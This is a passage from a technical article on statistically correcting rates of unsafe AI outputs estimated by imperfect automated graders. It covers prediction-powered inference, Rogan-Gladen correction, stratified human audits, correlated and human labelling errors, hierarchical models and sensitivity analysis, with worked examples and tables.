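The estimate's variance is smallest when λ = Jθ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)), which is 0.46 in the running example. About 46% of flagged transcripts are unsafe, against 0.15% of the others, so we should expect about 0.46 surplus unsafe transcripts for each surplus flag in the audit. PPI adjusts by 1 transcript for each surplus flag and the Rogan-Gladen correction by 1.19, so both adjust too much.

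At the best λ, the variance becomes

θ(1 − θ)/n × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human and grader labels, and

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)).

In the running example ρ² is 0.39, and the standard error falls from 0.31 to 0.25 points. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) explain in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that no asymptotically unbiased estimator can beat the factor 1 − ρ². This factor also gives a planning rule, since a grader with a ρ² of 0.5 halves the number of human labels needed for a given precision. Kim shows that the benefit of extra machine labels quickly levels off. To get the precision of 200 human ratings using a grader with a ρ² of 0.7, an evaluator needs 100 human ratings if it has 400 machine ratings, 65 if it has 2,000, and at least 60 however many it has.

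The joint likelihood reaches the same limit. In the example, it and PPI++ with λ = 0.46 both give an estimate of 1.02%. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent in large samples when both labels are binary. They also prove that plain PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the audit only to estimate the grader's error rates, not as direct evidence of how common the behaviour is.

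Chen and colleagues ran simulations with true rates from 10% to 90% and between 20 and 200 human labels. The intervals from PPI++ were typically 35–55% narrower than those from PPI. For the grader with 60% sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. They gave the estimators 10% of the human votes, or about 40 to 50 per comparison, and labels from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and the joint likelihood were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, with coverage close to 90%. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 1.

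The summary of this work on the ICML conference site makes a more cautious claim, that PPI-type methods are more reliable "often, though not always". The proof holds only if the audit has the same true rate as the target population. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it works even when the true rates differ, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

When the true rates do match, the Rogan-Gladen variance is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the human-only variance, so the correction is more precise than using human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. For a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when the true rate is 50%, and about 99% when it is 1%. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition and found that none of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met it, although GPT-4.1-mini did on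 AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for eight models that checked each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even with an idealised mix of correct and incorrect answers in the audit, only 6 of 56 pairs of models beat direct human auditing on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The best pair, GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B, saved about 30% of the human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the grader took four times as many human labels as a direct audit. These results count against the Rogan-Gladen correction with a random audit more than against graders in general, because PPI++ would not have lost to human labels in large samples.

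With a small audit, even PPI++ can be less precise than the human labels alone, because it has to estimate λ from those same labels. Mani and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ is more precise only when the correlation ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels. With 1,000 it is 0.03, far below the running example's correlation of 0.62, although the threshold does not apply exactly to rare yes-or-no labels. They also found that the usual PPI++ intervals tend to be too narrow, because the method chooses the λ that minimizes the estimated variance. Estimating λ on one half of the audit and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves, removes the bias from using the same labels twice but makes λ less precise.

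### Why savings rarely exceed a factor of two

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) expresses the benefit of a grader as a multiplier on the number of human labels. The multiplier is at most 1/(1 − ρ²). By the paper's main theorem, if the grader's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it grades, then ρ² is at most one half, so the multiplier is at most two.

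For a safety evaluation, the score is the share of safe outputs. In the running example, the grader agrees with the true labels on 98.86% of transcripts, which is below the model's score of 99%, so the theorem applies. The actual multiplier is 1.6. Perfect sensitivity would raise it to only 1.99, because the grader would still flag 1% of the safe transcripts. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise the multiplier to about 4.

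The rarer the behaviour, the more accurate the grader must be to more than double the effective number of human labels. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, the grader must make fewer than one mistake per 1,000 outputs. Dorner and colleagues show more generally that a grader with ε times as many errors as the model can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 2/ε, where ε is at most 1.

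The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no grades, the multiplier exceeded two only when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the grader's probabilities instead increased the multiplier, bringing it slightly above two for Llama 3 70B as well. Today's graders are far better, but so are the models they grade, and the theorem depends on how the two compare.

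An unbiased grader can be less useful than a biased one. The earlier grader with 570 misses and 570 false flags had exactly the right raw rate, but its ρ² is 0.18, less than half that of the biased grader in the running example. Dorner and colleagues prove that an unbiased grader can have any level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100% and still save no human labels.

### Choosing which outputs people read

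The factor-of-two limit applies to audits drawn uniformly at random. Because the grader has already labelled every transcript, the developer can instead sample separately from the flagged and unflagged ones. It then multiplies the unsafe share in each sample by the size of the group:

estimate = p × (unsafe share of flagged) + (1 − p) × (unsafe share of unflagged).

This remains unbiased, because the sampling is random within each group. If v₁ and v₀ are the true unsafe shares of the two groups, and people read h₁ flagged and h₀ unflagged transcripts, the variance is

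p² v₁(1 − v₁)/h₁ + (1 − p)² v₀(1 − v₀)/h₀.

A uniform audit of 1,000 transcripts contains only about 18 that the grader flagged. Nearly half of flagged transcripts are unsafe, so reading 18 leaves the exact share very uncertain, and this uncertainty accounts for three-quarters of the variance of the estimated rate. If people read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged transcripts instead, the standard error falls from 0.25 to 0.18 percentage points.

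The best split is given by Neyman allocation, which *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies to AI evaluation. Each group receives labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. This product is 0.0184 × 0.499 = 0.0092 for the flagged group and 0.9816 × 0.039 = 0.0383 for the unflagged group. About 19% of the audit should go to flagged transcripts and 81% to unflagged ones, which gives a standard error of 0.15 points.

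| Method | Standard error (points) | Human-only labels for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, random audit | 0.40 | 630 |
| PPI, random audit | 0.34 | 870 |
| Human labels alone | 0.31 | 1,000 |
| Joint model or PPI++, random audit | 0.25 | 1,600 |
| Half flagged, half unflagged | 0.18 | 3,200 |
| 19% flagged, 81% unflagged | 0.15 | 4,400 |

All six rows use 1,000 human labels and the same grader. Changing which transcripts people read does more than any improvement in the formula.

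The developer has to guess the standard deviations in advance, from a pilot or a proxy. *Active Testing* uses the variation among ten answers from a second model, and Shen and colleagues use the grader's own confidence. A rough guess is enough in the running example, where even an equal split gives most of the gain.

Splitting labels equally among groups can also make an estimate less precise. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by the confidence it reported, then estimated its accuracy, which was 80.5%. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.6 points for an equal split, 2.5 for a split in proportion to group size, and 2.4 for the ideal Neyman split. The equal split did worse because most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so it wasted labels on nearly empty ones.

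In Kim's examples, uneven sampling saves at most about 13% of the human labels. She assumes that human ratings vary equally in each group and that only the grader's accuracy differs. In the running example, the standard deviation of the human labels is about 13 times as large among flagged transcripts as among unflagged ones, so the gain is much larger.

### The few missed cases

The 0.15-point standard error is less reassuring than it looks because the audit should include very few unsafe transcripts that the grader missed. The 190 flagged transcripts should include about 88 unsafe ones, which is enough to estimate the unsafe rate among flagged transcripts. But only 0.15% of unflagged transcripts are unsafe, so the 810 in the audit should include only about 1.2. The estimate of what the grader misses therefore depends on whether people happen to find zero, one, two or three, and each one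 adds 0.12 points to the estimated rate.

There is a 29% chance that the audit finds no missed cases among the unflagged transcripts. The estimate is then about 0.85%, and the usual formula gives zero uncertainty for the unflagged group. A typical 95% interval would run from 0.72% to 0.98% and exclude the true rate of 1%. Over repeated audits, such intervals would contain the true rate only a little over 80% of the time. The equal split has the same weakness, with an expected 0.8 missed cases among 500 unflagged transcripts.

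*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in real data. The task was to estimate the rate of fraud among 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, using the true labels of 2.5% of them. Three methods used a model's predictions to choose which transactions to label, and their 95% intervals covered the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time. With uniform sampling, the intervals covered it 92% of the time. The model had given 39 of the frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so the guided methods seldom selected them. Wu and colleagues suspect that when a sample misses these cases, the estimate is too low and the interval too narrow.

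A Bayesian model avoids treating zero observed misses as proof of zero misses, but its result depends on the prior. Suppose people find no unsafe transcripts among the 810. With a flat prior on the unsafe share of the unflagged group, the 95% credible interval for that share reaches 0.45%. With Beta(½, ½), another common default, it reaches only 0.31%. The difference between these upper limits is about as large as the standard error of the whole design.

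Evidence from earlier audits is a better basis for the prior. If they had found that the grader caught 85 of 100 unsafe transcripts, a flagged unsafe rate of 0.85% would imply that the grader had missed about another 0.15%. This brings the estimate to 1.00%, the true rate, provided that the grader's sensitivity has not changed. Without such evidence, the developer can read more unflagged transcripts, or sample more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold for flagging.

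### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Developers often need to know only whether the true rate is below some limit, α. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the Rogan-Gladen relation into a test of this. They assume that the model's rate is at or above α, and certify the model only if the data would be unlikely if that were true.

The test first converts the limit into the raw rate that the grader would report there, α′ = f + Jα. It then subtracts a safety margin for sampling error, which for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model exactly at the limit is

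1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/n₀].

The model passes if its raw rate is below the threshold, which is α′ minus the margin. Suppose the limit is 2% and the audit happens to estimate s and f correctly. Then α′ is 2.68% and the margin is 0.64 points, so the threshold is 2.04%. The model's raw rate is 1.84%, so it passes.

Feng and colleagues also derive when this test is more likely to pass a safe model than a test based on human labels alone. With large samples, the grader must satisfy

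J² > [α² s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / (θ(1 − θ)).

In the running example, J² is only 0.71, below the right-hand side of 1.49, so human labels alone are better. In experiments by Feng and colleagues on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the noisy test had more power than human labels alone when the grader was good. Tests based on PPI usually had even more power, though less than a version of the noisy test with known values of s and f. Feng and colleagues still defend their test because it makes the grader's error rates explicit, which helps evaluators choose a grader.

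Feng and colleagues' guarantee is weak for rare behaviours. The risk of wrongly certifying a model is at most 5% plus error terms that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size. One of those sample sizes is the number of unsafe outputs in the audit. If there are only ten, the extra term could be larger than 5%, and Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare. An exact binomial test on the human labels avoids this approximation. With 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and a limit of 2%, a model passes if people find at most 12 unsafe transcripts, and a model with a true rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time.

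## When the grader's errors depend on the behaviour being measured

A random audit removes the grader's bias from an overall rate, even if the grader's mistakes depend on what the audited model did. It does not protect every other use of the grader's labels. The phrase "correlated errors" can refer to any of four problems:

- The grader's error rates vary with severity, topic or prompt inside the population that the developer audited.
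- The grader has different error rates on the audited outputs and on the outputs whose rate the developer wants to know.
- The grader has different error rates on two groups that the developer compares, such as two models. Epidemiologists call this differential error.
- The people who label the audit make the same mistakes as the grader.

### Variation inside the audited population

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 unsafe transcripts in the running example are blatant and 300 are subtle. The grader catches all the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones, for a total of 700 + 150 = 850. Its overall sensitivity is still 85%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 1%.

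This works for any pattern of errors. Dobi and colleagues give every item its own sensitivity or false-positive rate and show that the raw rate depends only on two averages:

p = s̄θ + f̄(1 − θ),

where s̄ is the average sensitivity over the truly unsafe items and f̄ is the average false-positive rate over the safe ones. A random audit contains blatant and subtle cases in their natural proportions, so it estimates the right averages.

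The averages s̄ and f̄ need the same weights as the rate. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content, so a post with a million views counts far more than a post with ten. If its labeller makes more mistakes on popular posts, a validation set that counts all posts equally will give the wrong s̄ and f̄. Dobi and colleagues therefore select validation items with the same probabilities as the main sample and apply the same weights.

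An audit of hand-picked cases can give badly misleading error rates. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims about nonexistent cities, films and scientists. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, not from people. The scorer caught 66% of the unsupported claims in a sample of 550 responses with many difficult cases, and 97% in a balanced sample of 288. Difficult cases are useful for finding failures, but a developer cannot use them to estimate average error rates without knowing how likely each case was to enter the sample.

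Even with a random audit, the corrected rates for subgroups will be wrong if the developer applies one error rate to all of them. Suppose half of the transcripts are about coding and half are about personal advice, and 1% of each are unsafe. The grader catches 95% of the unsafe coding transcripts, which are mostly blatant, and 75% of the unsafe advice transcripts. If the developer corrects both using the average sensitivity of 85%, the rates are 1.12% for coding and 0.88% for advice. The overall rate is still 1%, but the difference between the topics comes only from the grader's uneven sensitivity.

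Varying false-positive rates cause larger errors. If the grader catches 85% in both halves but wrongly flags 0.5% of safe coding transcripts and 1.5% of safe advice transcripts, the corrected rates are 0.41% and 1.59%. PPI has the same problem when it subtracts one average overcount from both halves, giving 0.51% and 1.50%.

### Using error rates from another population

Developers often want to reuse an old audit on a new model or a new set of prompts. Write s_a, f_a and J_a for the error rates and Youden's J in the audited population, and s, f and θ for the true values in the target population. The target's raw rate is p = sθ + f(1 − θ). The developer corrects it with the audited values, so the bias is

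(p − f_a) / J_a − θ = [sθ + f(1 − θ) − f_a − J_aθ] / J_a.

Since J_a = s_a − f_a, the last two terms in the brackets add up to −[s_aθ + f_a(1 − θ)]. This gives

bias = [(s − s_a)θ + (f − f_a)(1 − θ)] / J_a.

Fiedler derives an equivalent formula for benchmark accuracy.

Suppose the true rate is 1% and the grader's sensitivity is 85% in both the old audit and the new transcripts, but its false-positive rate has risen from 0.5% to 1%. The bias is 0.005 × 0.99 / 0.845, or 0.59 percentage points, so the developer reports 1.59%. Now suppose instead that the false-positive rate is 1% in both, but the new model's unsafe behaviour is subtle and the grader catches only 50% of it. The bias is −0.35 × 0.01 / 0.84, or −0.42 points, and the developer reports 0.58%. At this true rate, a half-point rise in the false-positive rate causes a larger error than a 35-point fall in sensitivity. If the false-positive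 rate rose from 0.5% to 1% and sensitivity fell from 85% to 50%, the two errors would mostly cancel by luck, and the developer would report 1.17%.

More grader labels do not help. The table shows the 95% intervals the developer gets by assuming a false-positive rate of 0.5% and treating both error rates as exact.

| Grader labels | 95% interval (true rate 1%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60% to 2.57% |
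| 10,000 | 1.27% to 1.90% |
| 100,000 | 1.49% to 1.68% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.55% to 1.62% |

Only the widest interval contains the true rate. The intervals should also include the uncertainty from the audit, which extra machine labels cannot remove, as Choi and colleagues point out. Enlarging the old audit would reduce that uncertainty, but the estimate would still converge to 1.59%.

PPI++ does not solve the problem. Fiedler shows that if the audit comes from another population, the PPI++ estimate is unbiased only when the tuning parameter λ equals 1/J, which reduces it to the Rogan-Gladen correction. In the running example, the variance-minimising λ of 0.46 would bias the estimate even if the grader's error rates were the same in both populations. If the true rate rose from 1% in the audited population to 2% in the target, the estimate would rise only to 1.39%.

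The developer can check the false-positive rate in the target population by reading a fairly small random sample of the flagged transcripts. When unsafe outputs are rare, the false-positive rate is almost exactly the raw rate times the share of flags that are false. Reading 190 randomly chosen flags would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. Getting the same precision from transcripts chosen at random from the whole population would require reading about 22,000. The developer can't estimate sensitivity this efficiently, because the missed cases are scattered among the many transcripts that the grader passed.

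### Comparing two groups

For a comparison, it helps to write the grader's error as a signed quantity. The raw rate exceeds the true rate by

b = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ,

which is the false flags minus the misses, as shares of all outputs. Subtracting the raw rate of group B from that of group A gives

raw difference = true difference + b_A − b_B.

Crayton uses this identity to show why a good overall score does not validate a comparison between two groups. The errors cancel only if both groups have the same signed bias, and equal error rates are not enough to ensure this when the true rates differ. With the running example's grader, the bias b is 0.84 percentage points for a model with a true rate of 1% and 0.92 points for one with a true rate of 0.5%, so the raw rates understate the difference between the models.

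Unequal error rates can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1.5% of the safer model's good answers, perhaps because that model discusses dangerous topics more openly while refusing to help. The safer model's raw rate is then 1.92%, while the model that misbehaves twice as often has a raw rate of 1.84%.

Crayton's experiment shows the effect in real responses. Six models answered questions about the nonexistent entities and then received follow-up prompts. A neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider, and a confident prompt expressed certainty that the model knew the answer. On 300 matched cases, the confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points as measured by the automatic scorer, but by 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8) as measured by the reference model. The scorer therefore overstated the difference by 7.0 points (interval 1.3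 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction under both measures.

The scorer applied rules to most responses and sent ambiguous ones to a language model. Its signed bias under any prompt is therefore the average of the two methods' biases, weighted by the share of responses each method scores. A prompt that produces more ambiguous answers can change this average even if neither method's bias changes.

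Correcting each prompt separately can help only if the audit is large enough. Crayton tried it for a prompt that pressed the model to give a confident answer, with 48 audited responses per prompt. The correction changed the estimated effect from 11.3 to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The reference model put the effect at 7.0 points. Labelling the matched cases directly was far more informative.

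Small audits also cannot show that the error rates are equal. Across the six prompts in the balanced sample, the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 error in 38) to 33.3% (7 in 21), but a test of equality was inconclusive (p = 0.11). Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference would take about 292 negative examples per prompt. By a similar calculation, distinguishing false-positive rates of 1% and 1.5% would take about 7,700 safe transcripts per model.

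Fiedler recommends reporting how much J differs between models as a warning sign of bias, but a stable J does not rule bias out. If sensitivity and the false-positive rate both rise by half a point, J stays the same, but an estimate corrected with the old rates is about 0.6 points too high. The two error rates therefore need separate checks, and Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both.

### When people make mistakes too

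Suppose 1% of transcripts are unsafe, and the human reviewers catch 90% of those but wrongly mark 0.5% of safe ones as unsafe. They would report a rate of 0.90% + 0.495%, or about 1.40%. Choi and colleagues show that human labels with such errors have the same kind of signed bias as a grader's labels.

If the developer treats the reviewers' labels as the truth, the grader's measured error rates are wrong as well. How they are wrong depends on whether the reviewers and the grader make mistakes on the same transcripts. The table compares the grader's real performance with what a very large audit would show in two situations. In the middle column, reviewer and grader errors are independent given the true label. In the right-hand column, the grader also flags every safe transcript that a reviewer wrongly marks as unsafe, perhaps because violent fiction misleads both.

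| | Real value | Audit, independent errors | Audit, shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 55% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1.00% | 1.09% | 0.59% |
| Corrected rate | 1.00% | 1.40% | 1.40% |

Human errors that are independent of the grader's make the grader look less accurate than it is, and errors that both share make it look more accurate, so high agreement between the reviewers and the grader does not show that either is right. The corrected rate is 1.40% in both cases, because the correction recovers the rate that the reviewers would report if they read everything.

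If the developer knows the reviewers' sensitivity s_H and false-positive rate f_H, the true rate in the audited population is (human rate − f_H) / (s_H − f_H). This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to people, and it requires no assumption about the grader. Recovering the grader's error rates requires more. Choi and colleagues assume that, among outputs with the same true label, the grader's decision tells nothing about the reviewer's. Then

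P(both flag) = s_H × sθ + f_H × f(1 − θ),

P(only the grader flags) = (1 − s_H) × sθ + (1 − f_H) × f(1 − θ).

These are two equations in two unknowns, sθ and f(1 − θ). Solving them gives the grader's real error rates if the errors are independent, but gives a sensitivity of 140% with the shared false alarms in the table. That value is impossible, so the independence assumption must be false, but milder dependence would produce a wrong number that looks plausible.

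One way to estimate the reviewers' own error rates is to test them on outputs that experts have already labelled. Dobi and colleagues compared single reviewers with a majority vote of three, using expert labels as the standard. The majority's false-positive rate was 1.9 percentage points lower in one policy area and 1.3 lower in another, so single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least that share of the acceptable items in those test sets. In a random sample of transcripts with a true rate of 1%, false positives at those rates would outnumber the real cases.

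*Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) notes that estimating disease prevalence and unknown test errors without expert labels requires at least two independent results per individual. One reviewer and one grader are still too few to estimate the five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each rater). With a third rater, there are seven unknowns and seven independent proportions, so the data can in principle determine all the unknowns, as long as the three raters make independent mistakes.

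That condition is hard to meet, because AI systems often learn from people. The AI in Cohen and colleagues' deer study learned from 2,869 images that people had scored, so it could have picked up any mistaken habits those people shared. A developer who rewrites a grader's prompt until the grader agrees with the reviewers creates the same risk.

### Partial pooling of error rates

A hierarchical model can replace a single pair of error rates with a pair for each model. In a common version, which Gelman and Carpenter used for medical tests, the log-odds of the error rates follow normal distributions:

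logit(s_m) ~ normal(μ_s, σ_s) and logit(f_m) ~ normal(μ_f, σ_f),

where m is the audited model and logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). The standard deviations σ measure how much the grader's performance varies between models. Adding terms for prompt type or language lets the error rates vary in those ways too.

Partial pooling reduces the average error over many models, but it can make the estimate worse for an unusual model, which may be the kind an evaluator cares about most. Suppose the average false-positive rate is 1%, σ_f is 0.3, and an audit of one model finds 20 false flags among 990 safe transcripts, or 2.0%. Pooling pulls the estimate down to about 1.6%. If the grader's true false-positive rate for this model is 2.0%, the corrected rate will be about half a point too high.

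Severity needs different treatment, because the developer does not know in advance how severe a new model's unsafe outputs are. If the grader catches all blatant cases and half of the subtle ones, its sensitivity is 85% when 30% of the unsafe outputs are subtle, but 60% when 80% are subtle. The developer can estimate this mix by having people read the flagged outputs. If 80% are subtle, the readers would find two subtle cases for every blatant one. Dividing each count by the grader's sensitivity to that kind of case gives the true ratio of four to one. The method fails for kinds of misbehaviour that the grader never catches, since none of them are flagged.

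Large hierarchical models can also go wrong in ways that are hard to see. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) investigated a survey of 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne, 77 of whom tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies. Their model estimated the test's error rates and let the infection rate vary with characteristics such as postcode, age and sex. As they added characteristics, the estimated infection rate fell towards zero. The estimate for the donors themselves also fell, so differences between donors and the general population could not explain the decline. The decline disappeared when they left test error out of the model.

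Kuh and colleagues trace the problem to weak priors on the effects of these characteristics. Each prior looked harmless on its own, but together they became more informative about the overall infection rate as the model grew. The model then attributed more positive tests to false positives, which lowered the estimated infection rate further. A safety evaluation with separate effects for dozens of models and prompt types also has rare positives and an uncertain false-positive rate. Before fitting such a model, the developer should check what overall rate its priors imply, and afterwards compare the result with that of a simple correction.

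### A model that nobody has audited

A hierarchical model can estimate the rate for a new model that has no human labels. It predicts the grader's error rates on that model from its rates on the audited models, assuming the new model resembles them. Suppose the average false-positive rate is 1%, sensitivity is 85%, and the new model's raw rate is 1.84%. If σ_f is 0.2, the predicted false-positive rate lies between 0.68% and 1.47% with 95% probability, so the true rate is between 0.44% and 1.38%. If σ_f is 0.5, the false-positive range widens to between 0.38% and 2.6%, and the true rate is between zero and 1.73%.

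The result therefore depends on σ_f, which is hard to estimate. An audit of 1,000 transcripts produces about ten false flags, so the log-odds of the false-positive rate have a standard error of about 0.32. Sampling noise alone makes audited models appear to vary by more than 0.2. The audit estimates sensitivity from about ten unsafe transcripts, so its log-odds have a standard error of about 0.9. With only a few audited models, the prior on σ largely determines the result.

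Grader labels on the new model's outputs determine only the raw rate, so they cannot change the relative probability of two explanations that predict the same raw rate. Two analysts who start with different prior odds on those explanations will still disagree, however many grader labels they collect.

The posterior can have two peaks. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) finds this in the Santa Clara antibody data, where a second peak at zero represents the possibility that all the positives were false. This peak makes the credible interval much wider. Standard error formulas for the Rogan-Gladen correction can fail to reflect the second peak because they are based only on small changes around the best estimate.

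### Ranking models without human labels

A developer may only want to know which model is worse. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, studied when graders can rank models without human labels. With two score levels, such as safe and unsafe, a ranking is possible if the grader has the same error rates on every model and flags unsafe outputs more often than safe ones. The raw rate is then f + Jθ, with the same f and positive J for every model, so the raw rates have the same order as the true rates, although the true rates remain unknown. If each grader has the same error rates on every model except itself, two graders and four models are enough for a ranking.

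With three or more levels, a consistent grader is no longer enough. Suppose a grader scores severity from 1 to 3 and produces these results for two models:

| | 1 (harmless) | 2 (mild) | 3 (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If the grader is always right, the average severity is 1.70 for A and 1.75 for B, so B is worse. But suppose the grader scores half of all mild outputs as severe and makes no other mistakes. Then 20% of A's outputs are actually mild and 20% are severe, while 50% of B's are mild and none are severe. The true averages are then 1.60 for A and 1.50 for B, so A is worse. Both explanations fit the grader's scores exactly, and in both the grader is equally likely to misscore a mild output from either model. Collecting more of the grader's scores therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right, but having people label a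 few of the B outputs it scored as severe would.

Merging mild and severe cases into one "unsafe" category does not always solve the problem. If the grader catches severe cases more often than mild ones, its sensitivity to the merged category depends on each model's mix of the two. Its error rates then differ between models, and the two-level result no longer applies.

### Sensitivity analysis

When the data cannot determine a quantity, the developer can show how the conclusion changes across its plausible values. For a raw rate of 1.84%, the corrected rate depends on the assumed error rates as follows:

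| Assumed sensitivity | False-positive rate 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.71% | 1.71% | 0.70% |
| 85% | 1.59% | 1.00% | 0.41% |
| 95% | 1.42% | 0.89% | 0.36% |

It is often easier to judge how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the developer wants to claim that the true rate is below 2%. If the grader's sensitivity is 85%, the claim fails only if the false-positive rate is under about 0.14%. If its sensitivity is 50%, the claim fails at any false-positive rate under 0.86%, which is close to the audited 1%. The developer should therefore check whether the grader misses subtle cases before making the claim.

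Crayton applies the same idea to errors in the reference labels. The two language models that supplied those labels disagreed on 4.75% of responses. If the reference rate could be wrong by up to five points under each prompt, the true difference behind a measured 7.0 points could be anywhere from −3.0 to 17.0. Only one of the three comparisons, with a measured difference of −16.7 points, would be certain to keep its sign.

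A Bayesian analysis can specify how far a grader may depart from treating all models consistently. Vossler and colleagues first assume that each grader is consistent across models, then add random effects of increasing size and plot how far the rankings move. The rankings were stable on four of five benchmarks. The exception was Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems with three score levels, where the reference scores came from graders that could see a reference solution. When the analysis assumed consistency, the 95% intervals for the models' ranks contained the reference rank only 56% of the time. Coverage rose to 72% with modest random effects and 90% with the largest. The developer still has to decide how large a departure is plausible, and must rely on judgement if there are no human labels from the new population.

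## Tests in which the true answer was known

Researchers can test a correction directly when they know the true answer. Some generate artificial data from values they choose. Others take a fully labelled benchmark, hide most of the labels from the method, and compare its estimate with the rate computed from all the labels. Repeating the test many times shows how often the method's intervals contain the truth, called their coverage, and gives its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Mean squared error equals the variance plus the squared bias, so a slightly biased method can have a lower error than an unbiased one if its estimates vary less.

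A simulated grader makes only the mistakes that its programmer gave it. Benchmarks include the mistakes that real graders make, but usually on tasks where right and wrong answers are both common.

### Artificial deer

Cohen and colleagues tested their deer model on 100 artificial datasets. Each dataset had about 2,400 images, in 500 sequences of one, three, five or ten. Three simulated annotators gave the right score about 95% of the time. Four of the six explanatory variables affected body condition and two did not, so the test could show whether the model missed real effects or found false ones.

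They compared the full model with versions that used only the human scores or only the AI's confidences, and with two common shortcuts. One averages the scores in each sequence and fits an ordinary linear regression. The other treats the AI's top score as the truth. Both shortcuts discard images where the AI's highest confidence is below a threshold. The table gives results for the first effect, whose true value was 0.2.

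| Method | Mean squared error (×10⁻³) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Effect detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores on 10% of images | 10.32 | 93% | 51% |
| Human scores on 50% of images | 3.40 | 96% | 91% |
| AI confidences only | 2.55 | 97% | 94% |
| AI confidences, human scores on 10% | 2.49 | 97% | 98% |
| AI confidences, human scores on 50% | 2.55 | 98% | 99% |
| Linear regression, 90% threshold | 5.82 | 78% | 79% |
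| Top AI score, 90% threshold | 6.86 | 81% | 69% |

The square root of the first entry gives a typical error of about 0.10, half the size of the effect. Adding the AI's confidences halves this error to 0.05. On their own, the confidences did better than human scores on about 1,200 images. Human scores added almost nothing to the estimate of this effect, although they improved the estimates of individual animals' condition.

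The shortcuts gave intervals that missed the true value too often. For one effect, the linear regression's intervals contained it as little as 71% of the time. Raising the top-score method's threshold from 75% to 99% increased the mean squared error for the first effect from 5.96 to 7.85, because the loss of data outweighed the gain in quality.

The linear regression has a further problem. The simulated AI put an average confidence of 0.6 on the true score y and 0.1 on each of the other four, so its average score was

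0.6y + 0.1 × (15 − y) = 1.5 + 0.5y.

This halves every real difference between deer before any thresholding, much as a grader with a J of 0.5 halves the difference between two models' flag rates. The shrinkage would also explain why the linear regression had the smallest errors for the two effects whose true value was zero.

The main limit of this test is that Cohen and colleagues generated the data from the same model they then fitted. The AI's errors followed the Dirichlet distribution that the model assumes, did not depend on habitat, and were independent across images. The simulation therefore shows that the method recovers habitat effects when its assumptions hold, but doesn't test what happens when they fail. It also shows that throwing away uncertain images is wasteful under those assumptions.

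A small violation could matter. If, among equally healthy deer, the AI's average score rose by 0.1 for each unit of open habitat, the model's estimate would include a false difference in condition of about 0.2 points per unit, because the average score rises by only 0.5 per point of true condition. This error is about as large as the smaller effects in the simulation.

The design also explains why human scores helped so little. The simulated AI tended towards the right score and the model's prior already assumed this, so there was no systematic mistake for human scores to correct. Cohen and colleagues predict that the value of human scores depends on how well calibrated the AI is, and they warn that their result may not carry over to other data. The simulated annotators also scored at least 10% of the images, whereas people scored less than 0.1% in the real deer study.

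### Error rates borrowed from another model

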